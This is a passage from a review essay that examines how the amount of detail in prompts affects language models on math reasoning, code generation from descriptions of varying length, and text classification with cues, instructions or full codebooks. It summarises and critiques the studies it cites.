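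A good plan for the specific problem can help a lot. Wang, Ma and colleagues (*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, 2026) had a strong model write a roadmap of intermediate goals for each problem, without the answers. On 35 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed with its reasoning mode off, the roadmap raised its success rate per attempt from 10.0% to 37.9%. A general instruction to break the problem down gave 9.6%, and a roadmap for a different problem gave 7.9%. The benefit came from what the roadmap revealed about the problem, not from the instruction to work in stages. A good roadmap gives away part of the solution, so this is another case where procedure and facts overlap.

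Models can fail even with a roadmap. In a larger set of 354 problems, Wang, Ma and colleagues gave six models the roadmap and then also the correct answer to every intermediate goal. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model could reach each goal separately but never solved the whole problem. Removing apparent grading errors lowers this range to between 24% and 37%. These shares would be much lower for mathematics in general, because the researchers chose problems on which an early version of Qwen3-8B had shown this weakness.

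### Instructions to be brief

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that an instruction to be brief made large models more accurate on some problems, which is surprising if models gain from writing out steps. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five standard tests and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Seven of the models then repeated those 115 with an instruction to be brief, which for mathematics meant fewer than 50 words. The accuracy of the large models rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while that of the small ones fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. Hakim's explanation is that large models elaborate too much and introduce errors as they go.

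Hakim's choice of problems is a weakness, because large models had done badly on them, and small models well, with one particular prompt. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording a question can change whether a model gets it right even when its average accuracy hardly changes. Almost any new prompt would therefore tend to raise the large models' scores on these 115 problems and lower the small models' scores, which is the pattern Hakim observed. Hakim did not include a second prompt with different wording and no limit on length, which would have shown how much of the 26 points came from brevity. Hakim also did not test brevity on the other 1,370 problems, where it might reduce accuracy.

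Hakim acknowledges the related problem that some of the large models in the second round had a strong tendency to overelaborate, and so treats the narrowing of the gap as an upper bound. The evidence on arithmetic is also thin, because only 13 of the 115 problems came from GSM8K, where the small models' lead of 13.1 points became a lead of 7.7 points for the large models. Accuracy fell for both groups when the prompt asked for the answer alone, so the results at most support shortening the working, not omitting it.

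### Newer models

Most of the models discussed so far are small or old. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal gains and took 20% to 80% more time. This fits some AI companies' advice to leave lists of steps out of prompts.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) tested prescribed steps in chemistry rather than arithmetic. Models had to choose simulated experiments that would reveal which of 20 mechanisms lay behind a reaction. One prompt stated only the general aims, while another prescribed four reasoning steps, such as predicting what each mechanism would imply for the next experiment. Across nine models, the prescribed steps changed accuracy by between −5.5 and +4.5 points. Every confidence interval included zero, although the intervals are too wide to rule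 out a modest effect either way. LLM judges nevertheless gave the written predictions higher average marks for all nine models when the steps were prescribed.

*Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) comes closest to testing prescribed steps in mathematics on current models. For each problem, an outside model wrote one useful plan and one plausible but misleading plan, and a separate check made sure that neither gave away the answer.

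| Model | No plan | Useful plan | Misleading plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.7% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.7% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% |

All the scores are multiples of one thirtieth, so there were presumably 30 problems. A useful plan helped a model solve at most two more problems, while a misleading plan led to as many as thirteen fewer correct answers. The models could solve most of the problems unaided, but two of them failed many of those same problems when they followed bad instructions.

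Incomplete plans did much less harm than wrong ones. Gemini scored 80.0% when a useful plan stopped partway, but 43.3% when the plan became misleading at the same point. Someone who is sure of only the first few steps would do better to write only those than to guess at the rest.

Training can reduce the damage from misleading plans, but it can also remove the benefit of useful ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-4B on misleading plans paired with correct solutions. After training, a misleading plan lowered its score on the 2026 AIME by 6.7 points instead of 20.0. But the model had learned to rely less on plans in general, and a useful plan, which had raised its score by 13.3 points before training, now lowered it by 3.3. Further training that rewarded only correct answers restored about half of the gain from useful plans, along with much of the vulnerability to misleading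 ones.

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which presumably need prescribed steps even less. The evidence so far suggests that prescribed steps help when they are correct and the model can carry them out but would not take them unprompted.

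## Writing programs from short and long descriptions

Explicit guidance should be most likely to help with tasks like programming, which is highly procedural and whose results can be checked automatically with tests. But a detailed description of a program can contain both what the program must do ("return the three smallest numbers in the list") and how to write it ("sort the list and take the first three"). A good model can work out the method without being told.

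Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, measured how pass@1 changes as descriptions get longer. They wanted to know whether models that did well on general programming problems did worse on specialist ones because the models lacked knowledge or because the prompts lacked detail. The general problems were the 164 short Python tasks of HumanEval. The specialist ones came from ParEval, a collection of scientific computing problems in C++, and included 60 ordinary (serial) problems and 60 that required OpenMP, a standard way of dividing a calculation among processor cores.

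### Forty-one prompts for each problem

Each original prompt has up to three parts: code that the function depends on, a description in English, and the signature, which is the line that names the function and its inputs. Zi and colleagues changed only the description. Their shortest prompt had none at all. For the longest, they gave GPT-4.1 the original prompt and a correct solution, and asked it to describe the solution step by step. They then cut this full description down in three ways:

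- A small model, Qwen3-8B, summarised it in at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 words, which gave 7 prompts.
- A program kept a random 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the paragraphs, four times at each level, which gave 16.
- A program deleted a continuous block of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences, starting from four different places, which gave another 16.

With the shortest and longest prompts, that makes 41. They call the framework PartialOrderEval because only some pairs of prompts can be ranked by detail. A 200-word summary ranks above a 50-word one, and the full description ranks above both. But two prompts that each keep 40% of the paragraphs may keep different ones, in which case neither is more detailed than the other. For the pairs that do have an order, Zi and colleagues ask whether

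p₁ < p₂ implies pass@1(p₁) ≤ pass@1(p₂)

or in words, whether a more detailed prompt always does at least as well. They conclude that this generally holds, though there is an exception on HumanEval.

### How scores changed with length

Zi and colleagues tested eight models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 families. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B:

| Description | HumanEval | OpenMP problems |
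|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.483 |
| 200-word summary | 0.921 | 0.800 |
| Full description | 0.860 | 0.967 |
| Original prompt | 0.866 | 0.667 |

On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from the first few words. The model reached 0.799 with 50 words and 0.860 with 100. The OpenMP scores rose more slowly and were still well short of their maximum at 200 words. The serial problems were in between, with 0.867 at 75 words, 0.900 at 150 and 0.983 with the full description, compared with 0.800 for the original prompt. (The scores with no description may look surprisingly high, but a function name such as "prefixSum" reveals a lot.)

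Longer descriptions did not always produce better results. When the program kept 80% of the paragraphs at random, the same model averaged only 0.747 on HumanEval, less than with a 50-word summary. Random deletion can remove a sentence that is essential to the task, while a summary can keep a little of everything. The sampling also seems to have scrambled the text. In the example that Zi and colleagues published, the heading for step 4 appears above the explanation of step 1.

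There is little sign that smaller models benefit much more from detail, as Kim had concluded. On the OpenMP problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose by 0.129, from 0.300 with the original prompts to 0.429 with 80% of the paragraphs. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose by 0.100.

To find out which details mattered, Zi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the contents of every summary. Nearly all stated the goal, even at 10 words. Longer summaries were much more likely to specify the inputs and outputs, explain what to do in edge cases (such as an empty list), and break the solution into steps. Zi and colleagues suggest that programmers prioritize these details. The advice is sensible, but the only evidence for it is that these details became more common as scores rose. They leave the experiment of adding or removing one kind of detail at a time to future work.

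### Requirements and solution methods

GPT-4.1 wrote the full descriptions from correct solutions, so they include the method as well as the requirements. The instructions to GPT-4.1 called the description "a hint for how to implement it". The summaries kept the method too. In one ParEval problem, the program must compute the running totals of a list, so that 1, 7, 4 becomes 1, 8, 12. This is easy on one core but harder to divide among several, because each total depends on the one before. The 25-word summary includes the method, which is to split the list into chunks, add up each chunk separately, and then adjust the results using the totals of the earlier chunks.

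Much of the rise from 0.667 to 0.967 on the OpenMP problems may therefore come from telling the model how to solve them. The original question about knowledge and detail is hard to answer from these results because the detailed prompts supplied the missing knowledge. The model could usually write the parallel code once it had the method, but this does not show that ParEval's original prompts were underspecified.

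The HumanEval results fit this explanation. The full description did no better than the original prompt on that benchmark (0.860 against 0.866), presumably because the model could already find most of the methods. As with prescribed steps in mathematics, describing a method helps most when the model would not have found it alone.

The 0.967 is also partly a result of how the descriptions were prepared. Zi and colleagues wanted the full descriptions to give Qwen2.5-Coder-14B a pass@1 of at least 0.8, and they edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 OpenMP descriptions to achieve this. The Llama models showed similar trends, however, so the editing cannot explain the whole gain.

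### Whether too much detail hurt

On HumanEval, the score fell from 0.921 (151 problems solved) with 200 words to 0.860 (141 problems) with the full description. In a preprint, Zi and colleagues suggested that very long prompts might cause redundancy or "cognitive overload". They dropped this explanation of the HumanEval result from the published version, but they still describe dips in general as a possible sign of information overload or confusion.

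The fall of 6.1 percentage points is less than two standard errors, which is close to what chance could produce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the standard error of a HumanEval score as about 4 points for a model with 50% accuracy. It is between 2 and 3 points for scores near 90%, and about 3.4 points for the difference between two such scores.

As with Kim's tasks, a paired comparison would be more precise. If the full description lost 15 problems and gained 5, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If it lost 20 and gained 10, chance would do so about 10% of the time. Zi and colleagues do not report how many problems were lost and gained, but another experiment suggests a plausible range. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) replaced precise words and names in HumanEval with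 vaguer ones. The 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder then solved 5 problems it had previously failed, and the 32B version solved 7. With gains of that size, the fall that Zi and colleagues report would be close to the usual 5% threshold for significance. Smaller differences deserve even less weight. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) compared system prompts on Java problems and found that differences of two or three points were not significant in paired tests.

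All the models declined slightly on HumanEval, which is some evidence that the fall was real. But they all received the same descriptions, so a few bad ones could have lowered every model's score. Zi and colleagues mention repairing only ParEval descriptions, and ParEval scores kept rising up to the full description. Mistakes in the HumanEval descriptions are therefore at least as plausible a cause as excessive length.

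### Removing one constraint

PartialOrderEval removes many details at once. Akli and colleagues also tested removing just one constraint from a prompt, such as a limit on the input or a rule about ordering. Across ten models, this lowered pass@1 by an average of 11.8 points on HumanEval, but by only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems.

They attribute this to redundancy. LiveCodeBench prompts include a long description, a list of constraints, input and output formats, and several worked examples, so another part of the prompt often implies the missing constraint. The same can happen on HumanEval. One task asks for a number to be inserted between every two consecutive elements of a list. Without the words about consecutive elements, the number could go anywhere, but the prompt still includes an example where inserting 4 into [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 4, 2, 4, 3].

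Redundancy probably contributes to the contrast, but most of it arises because the models had many more failures on LiveCodeBench that a changed prompt could turn into successes. With the original prompts, they solved on average 73% of the HumanEval problems and only 24% of the LiveCodeBench ones. Among problems that a model had originally solved, removing a constraint caused failure in about 20% of cases on HumanEval and 15% on LiveCodeBench. The average hardly moved on LiveCodeBench because newly solved problems offset most of the newly failed ones. Faghih and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reworded factual and mathematical questions.

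Akli and colleagues argue that some of the new successes came from removing detail that had misled the model. In one problem, a traveller must visit every city in a road network by the shortest route. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the length of the longest path through the network, which in the sample case is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. With the original prompt, the model subtracted the length of the longest single road and got 2 × 9 − 4 = 14. When the researchers deleted the line that limited road lengths to a billion, the model got 11. They think that the limit, together with a warning about large numbers, had triggered a memorised shortcut.

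This is possible, but such cases are hard to tell from luck. Counting vaguer wording and missing constraints together, Akli and colleagues found 96 cases in which at least two models did better on the same problem. By my calculation, we would expect about 90 if each model's improvements were scattered at random among the problems. The researchers call their study exploratory and their explanations hypotheses, which seems right.

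### Ten programs with the same misreading

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) points out that when a description is underspecified, the model has to settle the ambiguity itself and produce one program. As a safeguard, several research tools run the prompt repeatedly and ask the user a question if the programs disagree.

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (July 2026), Richter and Papadakis tested whether unclear descriptions produce disagreement. They used versions of 378 simple Python tasks from the MBPP collection that Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory for *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025). For example, a request for the n smallest items in a dataset became a request for "the smallest of a data group", which could mean one item or several.

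Richter and Papadakis grouped programs by behaviour rather than by their text. Given a set T of test inputs, programs P and P′ belong to the same group if

P(x) = P′(x) for every x in T

so two programs that reach the same outputs by different methods count as one. For each task they sampled up to ten programs, and stopped early if a second group appeared.

All ten programs fell into one group for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, depending on the type of flaw and the model (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3-32B). The programs often agreed on a reading that was not the intended one. On the ambiguous versions, GPT-4.1-mini's programs all agreed for 50.3% of tasks, but they failed the tests for nearly half of those (23.0% of all tasks).

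One of the original MBPP tasks, which nobody had altered, shows how this happens. It asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes different types of data. Suppose the list is [3, "apple", 7.5, 5]. The maximum could be the largest number, 7.5, or the largest integer, 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose the largest number, while the benchmark's tests expect the largest integer. Ten programs that all return 7.5 form a single group, so a tool that looks for disagreement would ask nothing. The programs would agree just as well if the description had explicitly requested the largest number. Agreement shows how strongly the model prefers one reading, but not whether the description rules out the others. (LLM judges can similarly agree with one another and still be wrong.)

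The grouping also depends on the test inputs. With the list [3, "apple", 5], both readings give 5, so programs that interpret the task differently would end up in the same group.

Drawing more samples helps, but it gets expensive. If a model adopts some other reading with probability r, the chance that k samples all miss it is

(1 − r)ᵏ

which is 35% for a reading that turns up one time in ten and a budget of ten samples. With 25 samples, all the programs still agreed for 23.8% to 61.6% of the underspecified MBPP tasks. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take about 300 samples to be 95% confident that no more than 1% of further programs would behave differently. For the 378 tasks, that would cost about $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten samples each.

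A program counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the benchmark's author intended, but most people would probably also take "maximum value" to mean the largest number. Some of the contradictory versions are even poorer tests. One asks for the n smallest items but also says to return only one, so a program has to ignore part of the request to pass. The models were therefore more reasonable than their failure rates suggest. But a user who wanted the largest integer would still get the wrong program, with no warning that the request could be read another way.

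Asking the models to spot unclear descriptions is also unreliable. Larbi and colleagues had seven older models, including GPT-4, label descriptions as clear or unclear. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.47.

Clarifying questions recovered some of the performance lost to ambiguous descriptions. Richter and Papadakis simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever the programs it wrote behaved differently, and a second model, which had been given the intended program, answered. GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below its 75.8% with the original descriptions. It asked nothing when its programs all misread the description in the same way. When they behaved differently, it asked only about the differences, so if every program had misread the main request, the question might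 be about an edge case.

Examples in the prompt did more to prevent the problem. The underspecified HumanEval tasks still contained sample inputs and outputs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 87.9% of them on the first attempt, only 5 percentage points fewer than with the original descriptions. A coding agent in a real repository might find similar clues in the surrounding code. For the mixed list, adding that [3, "apple", 7.5, 5] should give 5 would be enough.

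## Classifying text with five words or with a full codebook

Text classification tests whether detail gets in the way of interpretation better than Kim's decision tasks do. Deciding whether a message contains a promise takes some judgement, but researchers can score the model against labels that people assigned beforehand. Prompts for classification also vary widely in length. The shortest are cues of about five words, such as "All in all, the film was" placed after a film review. An ordinary instruction of about 25 words names the task and lists the permitted labels. The longest prompts are codebooks, which social scientists write for the people who label their texts. A codebook defines each category, explains borderline cases and usually gives worked examples, so it can run to 1,000 or 1,500 words.

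### From a cue to an instruction

Language models' reputation for being sensitive to wording comes largely from experiments on older models. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) cite some of the best known in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. Sclar and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 56 percentage points across 320 prompt formats. Alzahrani and colleagues found that small changes, such as reordering the answer choices, could move a model by up to eight places on a leaderboard.

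Pecher and colleagues noticed that many of these experiments, including the one by Sclar and colleagues, used cues that didn't tell the model what to do. Alzahrani and colleagues used instructions, however, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Pecher and colleagues tried their ten cues and ten instructions on three datasets: positive or negative film reviews (SST2), news articles on four topics (AG News), and multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), which count as classification only because the answer is A, B, C or D. They tested Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each model had a base version, which continues a text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests.

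The researchers scored the models in two ways. The first considers only the permitted labels and picks the one to which the model gives the highest probability as the next token. On this measure, instructions raised the average accuracy of the base Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews from 69.2% to 85.4%, and the standard deviation across the ten wordings fell from 7.3 points to 4.3. On exam questions, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 57.0% and the standard deviation fell from 14.4 points to 0.6, so the choice of instruction hardly affected accuracy.

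The large spread on exam questions came mostly from a few bad cues. Pecher and colleagues split the cues by how much probability the model gave to the labels after each one. The better group averaged 52.7% and the worse one 22.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Since all ten cues together averaged 43.6%, the better group must have had seven cues and the worse one three. Those three failed to get the model to answer the question at all, but a researcher who had tried only these ten cues might have concluded that the model was erratic.

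The other scoring method lets the model write and then searches its text for a label. With cues, the base model wrote the correct label for only 4.1% of film reviews, often because it kept describing the film. With instructions, it wrote the correct label for 72.7%, although accuracy still varied widely with the wording (the standard deviation was 21.3 points). Instruction tuning raised the average with instructions to 91.3% and cut the standard deviation to 1.3 points, but the tuned model averaged only 14.2% with cues.

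News articles are the main exception. When the program compared label probabilities, all the base models did worse with instructions than with cues. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cues with above-average label probabilities averaged 75.0% and the corresponding instructions 65.7%. Among the remaining wordings, cues averaged 65.9% and instructions 56.2%. Pecher and colleagues suspect a problem with the dataset or the models. The instructions may be part of the problem, because they offered the label "technology" for a category that also covers science. With instructions, the model gave this label, on average, less than half the probability it gave any of the other three.

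But instructions still helped on the news articles when the model had to write the label itself, raising accuracy from 3.5% to 50.8%. Cues with two examples for each topic did better, reaching 74.3%. Adding the same examples to the instructions appeared to have no effect for any model, on either news or film reviews. Even the average probability of the label "negative" barely moved, from 22.79% to 22.75%. Such a small change is hard to believe if the prompts really contained the examples, so the experiment is probably weak evidence on whether examples help once a prompt has instructions.

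### Token probabilities and linear probes

Comparing label probabilities amounts to a simple rule. If z is the prompt and t the text to classify, then

chosen label = the label y with the largest p(y | z, t)

The rule doesn't account for how large the probabilities are. On film reviews, the base Llama-3.1-8B with cues gave "negative" an average probability of 0.6% and "positive" 1.9%, so nearly all the probability went to other words. With instructions, the averages were 22.8% and 29.8%. On news articles, no label averaged more than 0.03% with cues.

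In Pecher and colleagues' own results, those news cues produced accuracies of 66% to 75%, where guessing would give 25%. This suggests that choices between such tiny probabilities are not more or less random, although Pecher and colleagues argue that they are. Two very small probabilities can still be in the right order. For instance, "good" and "bad" may both be unlikely next words after a review, but "good" will usually be more likely than "bad" if the reviewer liked the film.

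Label probabilities are still useful for choosing between wordings of the same kind. For every model, dataset and kind of prompt, the wordings with above-average label probabilities were more accurate than the rest. The correlation between probability and accuracy was 0.757 for Llama-3.1 and 0.337 for Llama-2. Label probabilities are a poor guide to whether a cue or an instruction is better, because on news articles instructions gave much higher label probabilities than cues but lower accuracy.

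Pecher and colleagues used linear probes to find out where cues go wrong. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a label from the total. Researchers train one probe per layer on texts with known labels. If a probe does well on new texts, its layer must contain the information needed to tell the categories apart.

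In the middle layers, the probes were nearly as accurate with cues as with instructions, except on exam questions, where instructions had a clear advantage for Llama-3.1. Accuracy peaked around layer 20 (Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers) and then declined towards chance. Pecher and colleagues conclude that the models mostly identify the category with either type of prompt, and that underspecification harms performance in the final layers, where the model turns its internal representation into a word.

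This is plausible, but the probes learned the task from a training set as large as the test set, which the model did not have. They can therefore find a reviewer's opinion in the activations even if the model is not classifying the review. The last layers prepare the next token, and "a" is a good next token after "All in all, the film was". These layers may be working normally on a different task, continuing the review.

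### Codebooks as prompts

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested prompts ranging from the equivalent of an ordinary instruction, roughly where Pecher and colleagues stopped, to a full codebook. They used three codebooks from experimental economics. One was for classifying chat messages in a game about shared money as promises or empty talk. The other two were for judging how strategically a player was thinking, one in a voting game and the other in a set of coordination games.

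The strategic categories come from a theory called level-k reasoning. Suppose each player picks a number between 0 and 100, trying to guess two-thirds of the average guess. A level-0 player picks without thinking about the others, so level-0 guesses average about 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and guesses 22. Someone who doesn't know the theory could read a player's message carefully and still not know which level to assign it.

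Çelebi and Penczynski divided each codebook into category definitions, a description of the game, the theory (for the strategic tasks only) and worked examples. Their main experiment tested every combination of versions of the first three parts. The definitions were either complete or cut to one line, while the description and the theory were each complete, shortened to one of two lengths, or absent. This gave 8 prompts for promises and 32 for each strategic task. Including further experiments on examples, formatting, wording and reasoning, they made about 703,000 requests to four models from early 2026: GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two open models, Qwen 3.5 397B and Qwen 3.5 9B.

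The accuracy of GPT 5.4 without reasoning was as follows. "Full instructions" means the definitions, the game description and any theory.

| Task | One line | Full instructions | One line and examples | Full instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting promises | 73.2% | 74.2% | 89.8% | 88.2% |
| Strategic level, voting game | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| Strategic level, coordination games | 49.6% | 81.0% | 70.0% | 81.7% |

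Full instructions added more than 30 points on both strategic tasks but only one point on the promise task. Çelebi and Penczynski call the strategic tasks learning-heavy because the model has to learn the categories from the prompt. They call the promise task recognition-heavy because the model can recognise a promise without first being told what one is.

Working out how a person was thinking from a chat message is an interpretive task by any ordinary standard, so these gains count against the claim that such tasks are better left open. But the categories were technical. The one-line prompt for the voting game asked the model to classify a player's level of strategic thinking as 0, 1, 2 or 3, without saying what the numbers meant. The full instructions supplied that missing fact. Here, what the model already knows about the categories predicts the benefit of detail much better than whether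 the task is procedural or interpretive. (There are only three tasks, though, and two of them share a theory.)

The factorial results for the voting game support this explanation. With one-line definitions, adding the theory helped a lot, while adding only the description of the game helped little or hurt performance. The description helped once the prompt also included the theory, presumably because the model could then connect the levels to what players might say. With the full definitions, neither addition made much difference for the two larger models.

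Full instructions also raised the scores of two smaller models, GPT 5.4-nano and Qwen 9B, by 16 to 26 points on the strategic tasks, although Çelebi and Penczynski say in their introduction that the full codebook does not significantly benefit smaller models. On the voting game, however, these two models did best with the full definitions and little or none of the background. They also remained less accurate overall. The headline figure of 82% to 88% agreement with human annotators is for GPT 5.4, while other models scored as low as 68.2% with the complete codebook.

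### What examples add to a definition

The 21 worked examples added 16.6 points, most likely because they showed GPT 5.4 which borderline statements this particular group of annotators counted as promises. The model may already have known what a promise was, but "We should all put in ten" might be a promise, a suggestion or empty talk, and the written definitions evidently did not settle enough of these cases.

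Examples and definitions could often replace each other. In the voting game, 13 examples with a one-line instruction did as well as the full instructions. In the coordination games, the codebook had only five examples, which recovered about two-thirds of the gain from the full instructions. Examples worked better here than in school arithmetic, probably because here they conveyed what the categories meant.

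### Reasoning as a substitute for content

A reasoning model might be able to infer what a vague prompt leaves out. Çelebi and Penczynski tested this by setting GPT 5.4's reasoning to high and giving it no worked examples.

| Task | One line | One line, reasoning | Full instructions | Full instructions, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting promises | 73.2% | 82.7% | 74.2% | 73.0% |
| Strategic level, voting game | 47.4% | 35.9% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
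| Strategic level, coordination games | 49.6% | 69.3% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

In the voting game, reasoning with the one-line prompt lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, perhaps because the model settled on a sensible scale that differed from the researchers'. In the coordination games, reasoning recovered a good part of the lost performance, perhaps because the model could partly reconstruct the theory. With the full instructions, reasoning made no significant difference to GPT 5.4's performance on any task.

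The promise results are more surprising. With reasoning on, the full instructions lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 73.0% (p < 0.001 in Çelebi and Penczynski's paired test). This is much better evidence than Kim's that detailed guidance can make a capable model worse at an interpretive task. The model may have done worse because it applied the written rules more strictly than the annotators had. Examples seem to fix the problem, since GPT 5.4 scored 88.2% with the full instructions and examples, and reasoning did not significantly change that.

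### Rewording and surplus detail

Like Pecher and colleagues, Çelebi and Penczynski found that wording mattered less when the prompt contained more information. They changed headings and lists into plain prose, removed the model's assigned role ("behavioral economist") and translated prompts into Turkish or German and back. With the full instructions, format changes had almost no significant effect on any model, and the translations changed accuracy by less than one point when the prompt included no examples. With the one-line prompt, format changes significantly affected Qwen 9B in half of the comparisons, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

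An opening sentence that named the kind of game improved GPT 5.4's accuracy by about 3 points in three comparisons, even with the full instructions. Çelebi and Penczynski count this as framing, but naming the game also gives the model a fact, or at least draws its attention to one. Assigning the model a role alone never had a significant positive effect with full instructions.

Adding further explanations and rationales to the codebook made the text 50% to 275% longer but did not significantly change GPT 5.4's accuracy. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text did not significantly change it either. The raw codebook, with its notes on payment and software for the human annotators, worked about as well as the cleaned version. Both the useful and the irrelevant additions affected smaller models and sometimes lowered their accuracy, but these effects mostly disappeared when the prompt also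 contained examples.

Extra detail therefore seems fairly harmless for a strong model, at least when the original codebook is good. These codebooks were unusually good because they define their categories through a formal theory and the messages come from games with fixed rules. Çelebi and Penczynski warn that tweets or parliamentary speeches would be harder to classify, and that many codebooks elsewhere in social science are closer to the study's one-line prompts.

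The other major limit is that they scored only the items on which both human annotators had agreed. Agreement on promises was modest before the annotators resolved their differences. Çelebi and Penczynski measure it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two annotators reached 0.48. Leaving out the messages they disagreed about is reasonable, since those messages have no agreed label, but it also removes the ones that needed the most interpretation. The results show how detail affects the clearer cases, and scoring where people disagree calls for other methods.

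### Conventions a model cannot guess

Medical texts give a similar picture with very different categories. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, gave models the guidelines that human annotators had used to mark diseases, chemicals and other terms in research abstracts. (The first author is not the Kim of *DETAIL Matters*.) They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of the model's marks that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct marks that it found:

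F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A mark counted only if the model chose exactly the right words and the right category.

The guidelines raised GPT-5's score from 0.46 to 0.73 on one collection, the NCBI Disease Corpus, and from 0.80 to 0.85 on another, where the task is to label only chemicals and diseases. The gain was probably larger on the NCBI corpus because its annotators distinguished specific diseases, classes of disease, combined mentions, and disease names that modify another noun. GPT-5 can presumably recognize a disease without guidelines, but it could hardly guess the exact boundaries of those four categories.

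Guidelines do not always override a model's interpretation of a word. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the NCBI collection, found that GPT-4o often failed to mark "tumour" as a disease. The annotators had marked it because their medical vocabulary listed it as one, but a reader might well consider it a symptom or a lump of tissue. The guidelines raised GPT-4o's score from 0.36 to 0.46, and revisions by a human expert raised it to 0.58.

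In the 2026 study, reasoning helped even when the model had full guidelines, unlike in Çelebi and Penczynski's study. GPT-5 scored 0.69 at low reasoning effort and 0.73 at high effort. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.55, while its ordinary model scored 0.29. Checking every phrase in an abstract against a long list of rules probably takes more reasoning than rating one message from 0 to 3.

### Definitions that compete with what the model knows

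Toxicity is a familiar concept, but organisations define it differently. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, to label comments from five collections, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive speech. Adding the collection's definition to the prompt raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%.

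The definition changed 11.3% of the labels, more than the small net gain suggests. Since there were only two possible labels, this implies that it corrected roughly 6.5% of all labels and made about 4.8% wrong. Across all the kinds of added guidance, including examples, prompts corrected 34.8% of the models' original errors. The rate was lowest, at 20.8%, for errors made with a stated confidence above 90%.

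Casanova and colleagues also gave the models the wrong definitions. A definition of hate speech written for one collection led to 82.6% accuracy on average, slightly better than the collections' own definitions, while a broad definition of toxicity in video games led to 76.4%. The models marked fewer comments when the definition was narrow and usually more when it was broad. But their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so a user could not have used it to tell that the definition was wrong.

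A better predictor of accuracy was how closely a model's own explanation of toxicity matched the official definition. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain the concept, measured the similarity, and found a correlation with accuracy of 0.41 after allowing for differences between collections. On a task that relies heavily on recognition, like this one, choosing a model whose explanation already matches the intended concept may help as much as describing the concept in the prompt.

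The name of a category is also part of the specification, and models may rely on it more than researchers expect. Mamaev and colleagues describe an experiment in which He and colleagues raised the average F1 score from 0.457 to 0.633 by giving models a richer codebook instead of only the category names. When He and colleagues then shuffled the names, so that each definition appeared under the name of a different category, every method scored below 0.20 on a similar measure. A model that followed the definitions would still have scored well. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that richer guidance can improve accuracy without ensuring that a model follows the rules. Researchers with an unusual definition of "protest" would probably do better to give the category a different name.

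### Contested categories

Some categories have no single correct definition. Researchers disagree about whether a strike is a protest or whether killing a general is terrorism, and each answer produces a different dataset. Mamaev and colleagues measured how much the choice of definition changes a model's labels. They took 25 published definitions of six concepts and had Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 label the same texts under each competing definition. The models could label a text "include", "exclude" or, if it lacked the information the definition required, "indeterminate".

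For two definitions d and d′ of the same concept, their measure is

δ(d, d′) = the share of texts that get different labels under d and d′

and they average it over all pairs of definitions. As a control, they calculated the same share for pairs of prompts that worded one definition differently. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the three models.

| Concept | Labels changed by another definition | Labels changed by rewording |
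|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
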